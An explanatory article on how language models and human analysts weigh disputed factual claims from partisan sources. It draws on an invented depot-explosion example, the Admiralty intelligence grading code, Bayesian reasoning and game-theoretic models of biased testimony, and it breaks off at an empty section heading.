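# How language models should weigh contested claims from interested and partisan sources

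## Contested claims, interested sources and how a language model meets them

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. People ask political questions of chatbots that run on language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Hostile parties give incompatible answers to many of these questions, such as who fired, how many people died or what a bill will cost. A contested claim is a statement of fact, true or false in principle, that opposed parties publicly dispute. Anyone who answers a question about such a claim has to decide how much weight to give each party's account. Even a reply that only lists the accounts weighs them, because one has to come first and one gets the most room.

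Courts, historians, newsrooms and intelligence services worked out rules for weighing hostile testimony long before chatbots existed. A chatbot does this weighing for the reader, who may never look at the sources. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), an international survey, 10% of respondents said they used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, though only 1% called it their main source. About a third of the people who use chatbots for news had asked one how reliable a news source was, and this use ranked high in places with little press freedom or little trust in news, such as Turkey and Hungary. In the 27 markets where the survey asked whether users clicked through to the original stories, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4%, fewer than half of those users, said they always or often clicked through.

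Van Green (2026) reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, published by the Pew Research Center, that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about that November's midterms. Of these users, 71% were checking things they had heard or read elsewhere, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the same survey. So a fair share of the people who ask chatbots about politics want help judging claims they have already come across.

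### Disputes of fact and disputes of value

Two people dispute a fact when they disagree about how the world is and some observation would settle the matter, even if nobody can make it. They dispute a value when they disagree about what is good, just or worth the trade-offs. A rough test is whether they would still disagree if both accepted every observable detail. Two voters may agree that a housing bill costs four billion a year and houses thirty thousand families, and still disagree about whether to pass it. The distinction goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who pointed out that statements about what is do not by themselves imply statements about what ought to be.

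Political questions usually mix factual questions with value judgements. "Did the army massacre civilians at the bridge?" contains several factual questions (did people die there, were they civilians, did soldiers kill them, did the soldiers mean to), and the word "massacre" adds a condemnation. "Can the country afford the bill?" combines an estimate of cost with a judgement about what else deserves the money. Answering such a question well requires separating these parts first, because evidence bears on the factual parts and leaves the rest open.

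Even a plain number can depend on how it is defined. A death toll depends on whether it includes the missing and people who die of their injuries a week later. The cost of a bill depends on the period and on what the government would have spent without it. Two honest counters can publish different figures, and a dishonest one can pick the definition that suits them. Once the definition is fixed, though, there is a right answer that more evidence brings people closer to, which is not true of the voters' disagreement over the housing bill.

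### Sources with a stake

An interested source gains or loses depending on whether people believe its claim. Examples include a company describing the safety of its own drug and a ministry describing the conduct of its own army. A partisan source is an interested source whose stake is loyalty to a political side. Partisan sources include parties, movement newspapers, rebel press offices and unpaid volunteers who want their side to win.

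Readers already heavily discount interested and partisan sources. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), a survey of Americans, 53% thought the Republican Party's campaign messages are rarely or never based on fact, and 47% thought the same of the Democratic Party's. It would be easy to turn this distrust into a rule of ignoring anyone with a stake in the claim.

A rule of discarding interested sources fails because people with a stake are often the only ones with access. An army that holds a town decides who may enter it, and the town's officials count the bodies. Rebels know where their own drones flew on a given night. The party that drafted a bill knows what its clauses are for. Survivors of an attack also have a stake, usually the largest, and the rule would exclude their testimony along with a ministry's. The sources that remain may still depend on interested parties. A foreign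 newspaper with no side in a war may be writing from a capital three hundred kilometres away and repeating what two press offices told it.

When a source has a stake in a claim, there is reason to ask how much weight its word deserves, and it may still deserve a good deal. The weight depends partly on how reliable the source is in general and partly on the particular claim, which is why intelligence services grade the two separately.

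### The depot explosion

In an invented example, a fuel depot explodes in a government-held border town. The government says that a rebel drone hit the depot and killed 60 civilians. The rebels say that a munitions store hidden there blew up and killed 12 soldiers. A clerk at the town's hospital tells a reporter that 31 people died, without saying how many were soldiers. A phone video of the explosion circulates, but nobody has yet established who filmed it. Forty websites repeat the government's figure.

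The cause and the death toll are separate disputes, and the government could be right about the drone but wrong about the 60 civilian deaths, or the other way round. There are also possible causes besides the two in the official accounts, since a drone may have hit a munitions store or the fuel may have caught fire by accident. The two sides are counting different kinds of people, so in principle 60 civilians and 12 soldiers could all have died. But each side presents its own figure as the whole toll, and read that way the figures can't both be right.

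The case also raises questions of value. People who agreed on every detail of the night could still disagree about whether a fuel depot is a fair target, or how much blame an army deserves for storing shells near houses. A user who types "Who is to blame for the depot?" is asking both what happened and who was in the wrong.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A chatbot's answer about the depot would depend on the text its model learned from, the later training that shaped how it answers, and the documents in its context when someone asks the question.

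The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual steps in training a language model. Developers collect a huge amount of text from across the internet, filter it and remove duplicates. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model repeatedly predicts how a text continues, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. The weights do not hold a list of facts with a source beside each, and much of the information about who said what is lost. A sentence that occurs ten thousand times generally affects the weights more than one that occurs once. If the depot exploded after the developers gathered their text, the weights contain nothing about the explosion, but they do contain a great deal about this government, these rebels and earlier explosions, which inclines the model toward one story over the other.

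Post-training follows this first pass and shapes how the model answers. Developers train the model on examples of good replies. They also use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from human preferences or, for work such as mathematics and code, from an automatic check of whether the result is correct. No such check exists for a death toll that is still disputed, so the model's answers about it depend mostly on examples, human preferences and any policy the developer has written down.

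OpenAI's published rules for its models call for factual accuracy and for "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, lists balanced perspectives on controversial topics as a default. A business that builds a product on Claude can switch this default off, for instance to generate one-sided speeches for debate practice. Neither phrase specifies what a model should write when one of the significant viewpoints is a false statement about an explosion.

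For recent events, retrieved documents matter most. In retrieval, the system turns the user's question into a search and adds passages from the resulting pages to the model's input. The model then writes a reply that draws on both the passages and its weights. A search about the depot could easily return nine pages with the government's figure and one with the clerk's.

*ConflictRAG* (2026) proposes an automatic method for handling disagreements between retrieved passages. It separates conflicts of fact, where documents contradict each other, from conflicts of time, where they describe different dates, and conflicts of opinion. For a conflict of fact, the method ranks the documents by criteria such as authority and specificity. For a conflict of time, it prefers the newest document, and for a conflict of opinion, it presents all the viewpoints and attributes each one. If a system misclassifies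 the dispute over the depot's death toll as a conflict of opinion, it will report 60 and 12 as two points of view, and if it misclassifies the dispute as a conflict of time, it will prefer the figure from whichever press office spoke last.

*Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models handle political documents that disagree. The researchers asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash where parties stood on issues in the 2025 German and Dutch elections, and supplied passages stating the parties' positions. Other language models scored the replies on whether they were faithful to the passages, impartial, and no more certain than the evidence allowed. No human checked the scores. In the German test, the average score was 97% with one clear passage and fell to 80%, the lowest of any condition, when the researchers added a passage that contradicted it.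 GPT and Qwen often followed whichever passage came first, while Claude mentioned both but covered neither fully. The preference for the first passage did not reappear in the Dutch test, so it may depend partly on the parties or the language.

In the same experiment, when the researchers removed the relevant passage, Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged the gap but often went on to answer from what they had learned in training. Of those answers, 93% of Claude's and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position. That is a respectable record for the platforms of well-known parties, but it is not reassuring about the depot case, where a model would have learned from training only what rebels and governments tend to do.

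### Three errors

Believing the loudest source means favouring a claim because it appears often or prominently. Forty websites that copy one ministry statement fill the search results without adding any observations of their own. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured how strongly repetition affects language models. They took fictional people, buildings and events from other researchers' dataset, made pairs of tables that differed in a single detail, such as a date of birth, and attributed each table to a made-up source. They then recorded how much probability each of 13 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) gave to either answer. When each source had one table, the models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts.

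Repetition overturned that ranking. When the same social media account's table appeared twice against a single government table, every model came to prefer the account's version, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. When two different accounts each had a table, the shift was about 34 points. But when the researchers put both account names over one table, the shift was only about 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's table. The effect therefore came mostly from the duplicated text and hardly from the number of accounts vouching for it. Telling the models to disregard simple repetition weakened the effect but in most cases did not fully restore the original ranking.

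It is uncertain how far this carries over to the best current chatbots, because the 13 models were fairly small and had to pick an answer without reasoning step by step. Still, the depot is a hard case for any system with these habits. The government is both the official source and the most repeated one, so preferences for institutions and for repetition would both pull the system toward 60.

False balance is the error of presenting two accounts as equally supported when the evidence favours one. Whether a reply commits it depends on the evidence available at the time. "The government says 60 and the rebels say 12; the toll is unconfirmed" may be reasonable on the first morning, although it leaves out the clerk. If investigators later published a list of the dead with names and graves, the same sentence would mislead. A model that has learned to treat controversial topics even-handedly can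 commit false balance by treating a dispute of fact as a dispute of value. The opposite error is false certainty, which presents a claim as settled when the evidence does not settle it. GPT and Qwen made this error whenever they reported the first of two conflicting passages without mentioning the conflict.

Adopting one side's framing is harder to spot, because every figure in the reply may be correct. Framing is the choice of words, presuppositions, emphasis and order that favours one side's reading of the same facts. "After the attack on the depot, the rebels denied responsibility" reports the denial accurately but presupposes the government's claim that there was an attack. "The arms dump that exploded on Tuesday" adopts the rebels' version in the same way. The framing can also come from the user. If a user asks "Why did the rebels bomb the depot?" and the model lists motives, it has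 accepted the disputed claim that the rebels bombed it.

Current models show few surface signs of partiality. Peters and colleagues had their judges look for praise, condemnation, loaded language and party views stated as fact, and the models averaged 98% on impartiality in the German test. They erred mainly by making a party's language milder than it was in the passage. But each passage opened with a plain statement of the party's position, so a model could hardly mistake whose view it was repeating. When forty news sites report "the attack", the model has no such statement to show whose view that wording reflects.

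## Grading the source and the claim separately: the Admiralty code

The Admiralty code is a two-character grade that an intelligence officer attaches to an incoming report. A letter from A to F rates the source's general reliability, and a number from 1 to 6 rates the claim's credibility, meaning how likely it is to be true. A grade of B2, for instance, means that the source is usually reliable and the claim is probably true.

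The code is named after the British Admiralty, whose Naval Intelligence Division developed it around the Second World War. Ewen Montagu, who worked in the division, credited its director, John Godfrey, with the idea. The two-character grades are a quick way to send an assessment along with a report, which is useful because the people who collect reports are often not the people who interpret them. According to SANS, a company that trains security analysts, the grades also let officers compare reports on the same matter that arrived weeks or months apart. NATO and the US Army later adopted the code, and analysts who track hackers now use it.

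### The two scales

The wording of the grades varies a little between manuals. The tables below condense the NATO version that Besombes, Cholvy and Dragos (2012) reproduced in *A Semantic-Based Model to Assess Information for Intelligence*.

| Source | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | Officers have tried and trusted the source and can depend on it |
| B | Usually reliable | The source has done well before, but some doubt remains in particular cases |
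| C | Fairly reliable | Officers have used the source occasionally and can put some confidence in it |
| D | Not usually reliable | The source has proved unreliable more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | The source has a record that deserves no confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Officers have not used the source before |

| Claim | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | The report certainly has a different origin from the existing information on the subject |
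| 2 | Probably true | The source may not be independent, but the quantity and quality of earlier reports make the claim likely |
| 3 | Possibly true | Confirmation is too thin for a higher grade, but the claim fits the known behaviour of the people it concerns |
| 4 | Doubtful | The claim tends to conflict with earlier reports or known behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | The claim flatly contradicts earlier reports or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
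| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | The officer has nothing to compare the claim with |

Under NATO doctrine, the letter and the number "must be considered independently of each other" (quoted in Icard 2024, *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*), because a good source can be wrong and a bad one right. A diplomat with a spotless record may pass on a forgery in good faith, and that report would be graded A5. A habitual liar may tell the truth about a troop movement that satellite photographs also show, and that report would be graded E1. A single blended grade would put both reports in the middle, and the reader would no longer know whether to question the source or the claim.

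Separate grading also guards against counting a source's reputation twice. If an officer gives a claim a better number because its source has a good reputation, a reader who sees B2 will credit that reputation in both the letter and the number. Letters and numbers will still be related across many reports, even when officers grade them separately. Reliable sources make true claims more often, so there will be many A1s and few A5s.

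F and 6 come last on their scales, but they are not the worst grades. An E means that a source has a bad record, while an F means that it has no record and may turn out to be excellent. Similarly, a 5 means that the evidence counts against a claim, while a 6 means that there is no evidence either way. A program that ranked sources alphabetically would wrongly place every new source below sources with a bad record. Professionals seem to avoid this mistake. In experiments that Icard describes, the average probability of truth they assigned to F fell between those for the favourable grades, A to C, and the unfavourable ones, D and E. The average for 6 also fell between those for 1 to 3 and those for 4 and 5.

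### Grading the depot reports

An officer needs some history to grade the depot reports, so suppose the following. The government's press office usually gets the place and time of an explosion right but has inflated civilian deaths before. The rebels' statements about explosions have proved false more often than true. No officer has dealt with the hospital clerk. There have been both drone strikes and hidden munitions stores in this war.

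| Report | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Government: a rebel drone hit the depot | C3 | Mixed record; the rebels have flown drones here before |
| Government: 60 civilians died | C4 | Mixed record; the clerk and the rebels give lower totals |
| Rebels: a hidden munitions store blew up | D3 | Poor record; the army has stored shells in towns before |
| Rebels: 12 soldiers died | D4 | Poor record; the clerk and the government give higher totals |
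| Clerk: 31 people died | F4 | No record; the figure conflicts with both official ones |
| Phone video of the explosion | F6 | Unknown source; nobody has yet tied the footage to this place and night |
| Forty websites: 60 civilians died | None | They repeat the government's report |

Both causes get a 3 because both could be true at once, even though each side denies the other's story. All three death tolls get a 4 because each figure conflicts with the other two.

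Anyone who picked the toll with the best grade would choose the government's 60 because its press office has a C, although no evidence from the night favours 60 over 31. The clerk's report gets a poor number because the number scale compares a new report with whatever is already on file, however poor the file is, so a lone accurate witness who contradicts two press offices looks doubtful. The grades are more useful as a list of things to find out. The clerk's F means that a few phone calls about who the clerk is and where the figure came from could change the assessment a good deal.

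NATO's wording could also mislead anyone grading the government's figure. A claim can be graded 2 even when nobody can guarantee that its sources are independent, provided that the quantity and quality of earlier reports make it likely. An officer who counted forty web pages as sufficient quantity could raise the figure of 60 from doubtful to probably true. The language models that Schuster and colleagues tested made much the same mistake when a duplicated table swayed their answers.

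Police services use shorter variants of the code. British police forces grade sources as reliable, untested or not reliable, which rightly puts a new source in the middle. Their five grades for information mostly record how the source came to know it: directly, indirectly with corroboration, indirectly without corroboration, or by an unknown route. The last grade is for information that officers suspect is false. Europol, the European Union's police agency, uses four letters and four numbers. The letter X marks a source that nobody can assess, and the numbers distinguish what a source knows personally from what it has heard. In the depot case, the Admiralty code would give F4 both to a clerk who counted 31 bodies and to a clerk who overheard the number in a corridor. The police scales are an improvement here because they would separate the two.

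### How officers grade in practice

The first good evidence on whether officers grade separately came from a US Army field exercise. Baker, McKendry and Mace examined 695 pairs of grades from it in work published in 1968. According to Icard, 608 of the pairs (87%) gave the source and the claim matching grades (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), and 518 of those were B2. No officer used E1 to E4 or F1 to F5, so nobody rated a claim from an unreliable source as even possibly true, and nobody who could not judge a source judged its claim. These officers would have graded the depot clerk's report F6, and the figure of 31 would probably have been left out of the analysis.

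Some of this clustering is reasonable, because good sources tend to make true claims and an officer with no other information can judge a claim only by its source. B2 is also a comfortable grade to give, since it presents a report as valuable without committing the officer to much. But the two grades are separate so that officers can record the unusual cases where a source's reliability and a claim's credibility differ, and these officers recorded almost none.

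In a follow-up study, Baker and Mace compared grades from officers on an intelligence course with the instructors' answers. The officers differed from the instructors on 15% of source grades and 49% of claim grades. A flow chart of simple questions, meant to lead them to the right grade, did not help.

*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) is the fullest early study. Thirty-seven US Army captains, close to finishing an intelligence course, did the same paper tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, they imagined that a computer fault had deleted half of each grade, and they estimated the chance of each possible missing half. For example, they estimated how likely it was that a source rated B had been paired with a 4. Ten captains gave each number the same chance, as someone would who believed the two scales were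 unrelated. The other 27 thought the number matching the letter was most likely, such as 2 for B, and gave steadily lower chances to numbers further from it. These answers reflect only which grades the captains expected to see, and their expectations may have been quite realistic. It is more telling that 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgements separately.

Samet also measured which grade mattered more to the captains. They read pairs of reports, each predicting an attack on a different camp, where one had the better letter and the other the better number. They bet on the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. When they assigned probabilities to the combined grades, a drop of two letters lowered the probability about as much as a drop of one number. On average, they gave an E1 report a probability of about 0.75 and an A5 report less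 than 0.4.

The captains largely agreed on the order of the grades but disagreed on the probabilities they implied. Samet ranked each captain's probabilities for the 25 combinations and compared every pair of captains. The average correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the captains' estimates of the chance that a "possibly true" report was true ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, as did their estimates for a report from a "fairly reliable" source.

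Later researchers asked whether mismatched grades such as A5 and E1 are harder to use than matched ones. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, ran two experiments with 57 participants in total. Participants used the grades to judge how likely information was to be accurate, and later judged some of the same grades again. Their two answers differed more for A5 and E1 than for A1 and E5, which suggested that conflicting grades made people's judgments less consistent.

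That finding has not held up well. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (2025), Kelly, Budescu and colleagues tested 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and then 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each person saw six pairs of grades with no report attached, and rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with those grades would be and how likely they would be to use it. They gave most of the ratings twice.

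The researchers noticed that the error score in the 2023 study tended to be lower for answers near the ends of the scale, where people put A1 and E5. They devised a score that is slightly biased in the opposite direction. With it, partly mismatched pairs such as A3 and C1 had the lowest error in both groups, and the researchers got the same result when they rescored the 2023 data. It is fairer to compare A5 and E1 with C3, because all three get answers near the middle of the scale. In the 2023 data, C3 produced steadier answers than E1, but its advantage over A5 was too small to rule out chance. It is therefore still unclear whether mismatched grades confuse people.

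In the 2025 experiments, a better letter and a better number both raised every rating, and for most questions neither mattered consistently more. The exception was trustworthiness, for which participants generally preferred the pair with the better letter. They were rating the information, but the word "trustworthiness" drew their attention to the source. Analysts rated E1 as more accurate than A5, a weaker version of the preference Samet found, while the public showed no clear difference. Kelly and colleagues suggest that Samet's realistic reports may explain why his captains relied so heavily on the number. Overall, the analysts did not differ much from the public, but only 62% of them already knew the scales, so the study was not really a test of experts in the code.

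### Objections to the scales

The verbal labels are vague, as the captains' wide ranges show, and their definitions can differ between versions of the scale. In the version Icard reproduces, a 4 covers a possible claim on a subject with no other information. In the NATO wording, a 4 requires some conflict with earlier reports. A completely new claim could therefore be rated "doubtful" under one version and impossible to judge under the other.

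The label "confirmed" causes more serious trouble. It sits above "probably true" on the scale, so it looks like the grade for certain truth, but its definition concerns whether independent sources agree. Besombes and colleagues point out that several sources can agree on something false. They also describe a report that some sources support and others contradict, which fits the definitions of both a 1 and a 5. If a second clerk at the depot town's hospital, working from a separate list, also counted 31, the clerk's figure would meet the condition for a 1 while contradicting both press offices, and an officer who followed the manual exactly would have no way to choose between the two grades.

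The code also gives a source a single letter for every subject it talks about. The government press office's C is roughly an average of its good record on places and times and its bad record on casualties. That grade is too low for its statement of when the depot exploded and too high for its count of the dead. Samet suggested rating the same source separately for different kinds of information, which would address this problem but require more bookkeeping.

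Motive is harder to express in the code. A source's record mixes honest mistakes with lies, and the US Army's definitions combine authenticity, trustworthiness and competence in a single reliability letter. A press office may have told the truth for years about matters where the truth did it no harm. That record is weak evidence of whether it will tell the truth when its own army's shells may have killed people, and the officer grading the source has nowhere in the code to note the difference.

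### Formal repairs

Two groups of researchers have tried to repair the code by stating it formally. Besombes and colleagues give each report an initial score between 0 and 1, equal to the reliability of its source. A human operator then judges how strongly each related report confirms or contradicts it, from +1 (full confirmation) to −1 (full contradiction). To calculate the new score, the method multiplies each related report's score by that judgement, averages the results, adds 1 and divides by 2.

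If the clerk has a score of 0.6 and the rebels 0.4, and both fully contradict the government's figure of 60, the average is −0.5 and the figure's new score is 0.25. Adding the forty websites, each with a score of 0.5 and in full agreement, raises the average to about 0.45 and the new score to 0.73. The formula can handle a report that deserves both a 1 and a 5, because it combines support and contradiction in one sum. But copies distort the score unless the operator removes them first.

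Icard works in the opposite order, starting with the claim. The method is a dynamic logic, a formal system for describing how new information changes beliefs. The officer's prior beliefs make some possible situations more plausible than others, and this ordering gives the claim a starting grade from 1 to 6. The source's letter then adjusts that grade to produce a single credibility rating. Icard chose this order because experiments such as Samet's show that officers already judge mainly by credibility and use reliability as a correction. The logic therefore describes officers' reasoning well, but that alone doesn't show that the reasoning is sound.

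A simplified version groups each scale into good, neutral and bad, which yields nine types of message, from a true statement by an honest source down to a false one by a dishonest source. Icard ranks a false statement by an honest source above a true one by a dishonest source because the honest source did not mean to deceive. This ranking is sensible for deciding which sources to keep talking to, but someone who only wants to know how many people died at the depot is better served by the dishonest source's true report.

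### A probability instead of a grade

Samet concluded that the Army should replace the two grades on each report with one number, the probability that the report is true. The number would reflect all available information, including the source's record, other reports that agree or disagree, and the circumstances. The Army would still keep a running record of each source's reliability and use it as the starting estimate when nothing else is known.

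The argument for replacing the two grades with a single probability is strong. "Probably true" sounds like a final verdict, but an officer who grades the claim separately has to leave out the source's record, which is often the best evidence. The code also gives no method for combining the source's letter with the claim's number, and captains who combined them by feel got widely different answers. A probability of 0.7 means the same to every reader who understands probabilities, in any language, and a computer can work with it directly. Unlike the grades, probabilities can also be checked against outcomes. About 70% of the reports an officer rates at 0.7 should turn out to be true, and if only half do, the officer is overconfident.

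The results from Kelly and colleagues are consistent with this, since perceived accuracy best predicted whether people would use the information. But Samet expected that it would be very difficult to get officers to give probabilities that matched the facts, and thought they would need training with regular feedback. For many wartime claims, such as a disputed death toll, that feedback may arrive years late or never.

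A defender of the code can also reply that a single number doesn't show why a claim scored low. A claim might get 0.4 because nobody knows the source, or because two well-placed sources disagree. A background check could change the number a lot in the first case but probably not in the second. The code distinguishes the two cases by grading the first F3 and the second B4. Separate grades also let a frontline officer grade a source's record without seeing everything headquarters has on file, and let an analyst who later learns that the source was lying change the letter without redoing the rest. The captains' close agreement on the order of the grades suggests that the code works reasonably well for deciding which report to read first. Sixteen of the 37 opposed moving to a single scale, and most of them blamed the problems on officers' misuse of the scales rather than the scales themselves.

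The two approaches are compatible if they serve different stages of the work. An analyst can keep separate notes on source and claim while collecting reports, then give a probability at the end. Similarly, a chatbot answering about the depot can say that the toll was probably well below 60. The user also needs to know that this estimate relies on a hospital clerk whose record nobody has checked, because that is the part most likely to change.

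## What a source's interest does to its testimony

An interested source might well make the same claim even if it were false, so its word counts for less. Bayes' rule, which is used in probability theory to revise a belief given new evidence, provides a way to calculate the effect of each report. Divide the probability that the source would make the report if the claim is true by the probability that it would do so if the claim is false. The result is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the old odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

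Suppose the probability that a rebel drone hit the depot starts at 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. If a drone did hit it, the government would almost certainly announce the strike, say with a probability of 0.95. If something else caused the explosion, the government would still like to blame the rebels, and might announce a strike with a probability of 0.70. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.70, or about 1.36, so the announcement raises the probability only to 0.58.

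An observer with no stake and equally good access might report a non-existent drone only 5% of the time. The same announcement from that observer would have a likelihood ratio of 19 and raise the probability to 0.95. Both sources are equally likely to report a real drone, so the government's announcement is weaker evidence only because the government would probably report a drone even if there had been none.

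Now suppose that the rebels admitted the strike. They would often keep quiet about a strike that killed civilians, so the probability of an admission might be 0.30 if they did it and 0.01 if they did not. The ratio is 30, and the probability that they did it rises to 0.97. The same four guesses also determine how much a missing announcement or admission should change the probability.

| Event | Probability if a drone hit | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | New probability of a drone |
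|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government announces a strike | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 0.58 |
| Government announces no strike | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Rebels admit a strike | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.97 |
| Rebels do not admit a strike | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

In the depot case, the government announced a strike and the rebels did not admit one. If neither side's statement affected the other's, the two ratios multiply to 0.96 and the probability of a drone is 0.49, almost the same as before the two statements. The forty websites that copy the announcement don't justify multiplying by 1.36 again.

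### Statements against interest

A statement that hurts the person who makes it usually deserves more weight than one that helps them. US federal courts normally exclude hearsay, but if a witness is unavailable, they can admit an earlier statement so damaging to the witness that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, applied similar reasoning to political advice. A leader can sometimes do better by consulting an adviser with a known bias, because advice that goes against the bias is especially informative.

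The rule's weak point is its assumption that false admissions are rare. Armed groups sometimes claim attacks they did not carry out, to look strong. If the probability of a false admission is 0.20 instead of 0.01, the ratio drops from 30 to 1.5 and the admission raises the probability of a drone only to 0.60. So before giving an admission extra weight, one has to ask whether it hurts the speaker and with which audience, since an admission that embarrasses the rebels abroad may help them recruit at home.

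A source can also admit one thing to get another claim believed. If the rebels said that their drone had hit a hidden munitions store, admitting that the drone was theirs would be against their interest, but the claim about the store would help excuse the strike, so only the admission would deserve the extra weight. The court rule guards against staged admissions. In a criminal case, it requires corroborating circumstances for a statement that exposes its maker to prosecution, since someone with little to lose might confess to clear a friend.

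Staging an admission is harder when it comes with evidence that only the guilty party can easily produce. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* models legal proceedings in which the effort needed to produce evidence depends on how a party behaved. The model is about deterring bad conduct, not finding the truth, but the idea also applies here. Rebels who falsely claimed to have flown a drone into the depot would have to fake the camera footage that the real attackers could easily publish.

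### Why interest alone never refutes a claim

A report counts against its own claim only if its likelihood ratio is below 1, meaning that the source is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true. Interest doesn't have that effect by itself, because a government that wants to blame the rebels also wants to blame them when they are responsible. If it would blame them whatever happened, the ratio is exactly 1, and its announcement shouldn't change the reader's belief.

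Someone who reasons "they would say that, so it isn't true" is treating the announcement as evidence for the other side rather than just ignoring it. In a two-sided dispute, this error would "refute" both the drone account and the munitions-store account, so which one a person rejects depends on whose motives come up first.

A claim can become less probable after an interested party makes it, if the party fails to back it up when it easily could. Suppose that half of all drone strikes leave a radar record, that the government would publish such a record nine times out of ten, and that it can't forge one. The probability of seeing no record is then 0.55 if a drone struck and 1 if none did. After an announcement without a record, the probability of a drone strike is about 0.43, lower than before the government spoke. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) uses this reasoning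 to explain why a weak argument can backfire. A speaker who badly wants to persuade would have used strong evidence if it existed, so its absence suggests that there isn't any.

### Cheap talk

Game theorists have studied what an interested party can credibly communicate to an audience that knows about the interest. In a cheap-talk game, the speaker can lie freely and the audience cannot check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed such a game, in which a sender knows a number, such as a death toll, and a receiver acts on the sender's message. They proved that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the number falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in one of the proofs and repaired it,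 so the theorem still holds.

Suppose the ministry knows how many people died at the depot, the public thinks every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the ministry wants the public to believe the death toll was 10 higher than it was. An exact figure from the ministry can't be credible, because the ministry would add 10 if the public took the figure at face value, and 20 if the public subtracted 10.

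A vaguer report, "under 30" or "over 30", can be credible. The public would estimate the toll at the middle of the reported range, which is 15 for the first and 65 for the second. A ministry with exactly 30 dead would like the public to believe 40, which is 25 away from either estimate, so it has no preference between the two reports. With fewer dead it prefers the lower estimate and with more dead the higher one, so it reports the correct range. No finer division would be credible with these numbers. If the ministry wanted to add 25 deaths or more, even the two-range report would carry no information. On this reading, the ministry's "60" means only "over 30", which is compatible with the clerk's 31.

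Crawford and Sobel also showed, under some further assumptions, that communication becomes more informative as the two parties' preferences get closer. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker can reveal everything if both parties want the same thing, but if one side's gain is always the other's loss, the listener does no better by listening than by ignoring the speaker.

### Disclosure and informative silence

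Disclosure games make the opposite assumption about lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the speaker in these games as able to withhold information but not to falsify it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) was one of the founding works. The usual example is a market where each seller has a trustworthy certificate of quality. Sellers of the best goods show their certificates. Buyers then assume that anyone who shows nothing has worse goods, so sellers of the second-best goods gain by showing theirs too, and so on down. In the end, only sellers of the worst goods stay silent, and buyers correctly infer that their goods are the worst.

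This reasoning requires buyers to know that the seller has a certificate. A government might not have a radar record of the drone, or might withhold one because it reveals where the radar is. A source's silence implies less as the number of possible innocent reasons for it grows.

A source can also withhold information by reporting only some of the truth. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an investigator, paid by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. The rebels could do the same by publishing twelve genuine funeral notices for soldiers and none for civilians. A reader could verify every notice and still get the wrong total.

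### When competing sides reveal the truth

Courts let two hostile parties argue in the hope that each will expose what the other hides. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when this works, assuming that parties can hide facts but not falsify them. A decision-maker who knows what a party wants and what it could have shown may need to hear only that party, which has to reveal the facts because the decision-maker will be suspicious of anything missing. Competition can help a less sophisticated decision-maker if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because any false conclusion then hurts some party that has the facts to correct it.

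Political disputes often fail to meet these conditions. Press offices can lie, and a reader may be unable to check for months. The side hurt by a falsehood may lack the facts to correct it. The rebels, for example, can't enter the hospital to count bodies. Both sides may also want to hide the same fact. If the fuel caught fire during a smuggling deal that profited both government officers and rebel commanders, neither side would say so, even if they disagreed fiercely about drones.

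A source may also distort its testimony to please its audience. *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (Thaler, 2021) reports an experiment in which people sent messages about political facts to receivers whose party they knew. Senders with an incentive to be rated as truthful were about 7 percentage points less truthful than senders without one, mainly because they sent false messages when the truth was awkward for the receiver's party. Receivers did not allow for this and rated both groups as about equally truthful. Competition between sources does little to expose falsehoods if each source can keep its audience by telling it what it wants to hear.

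### A model of motivated testimony

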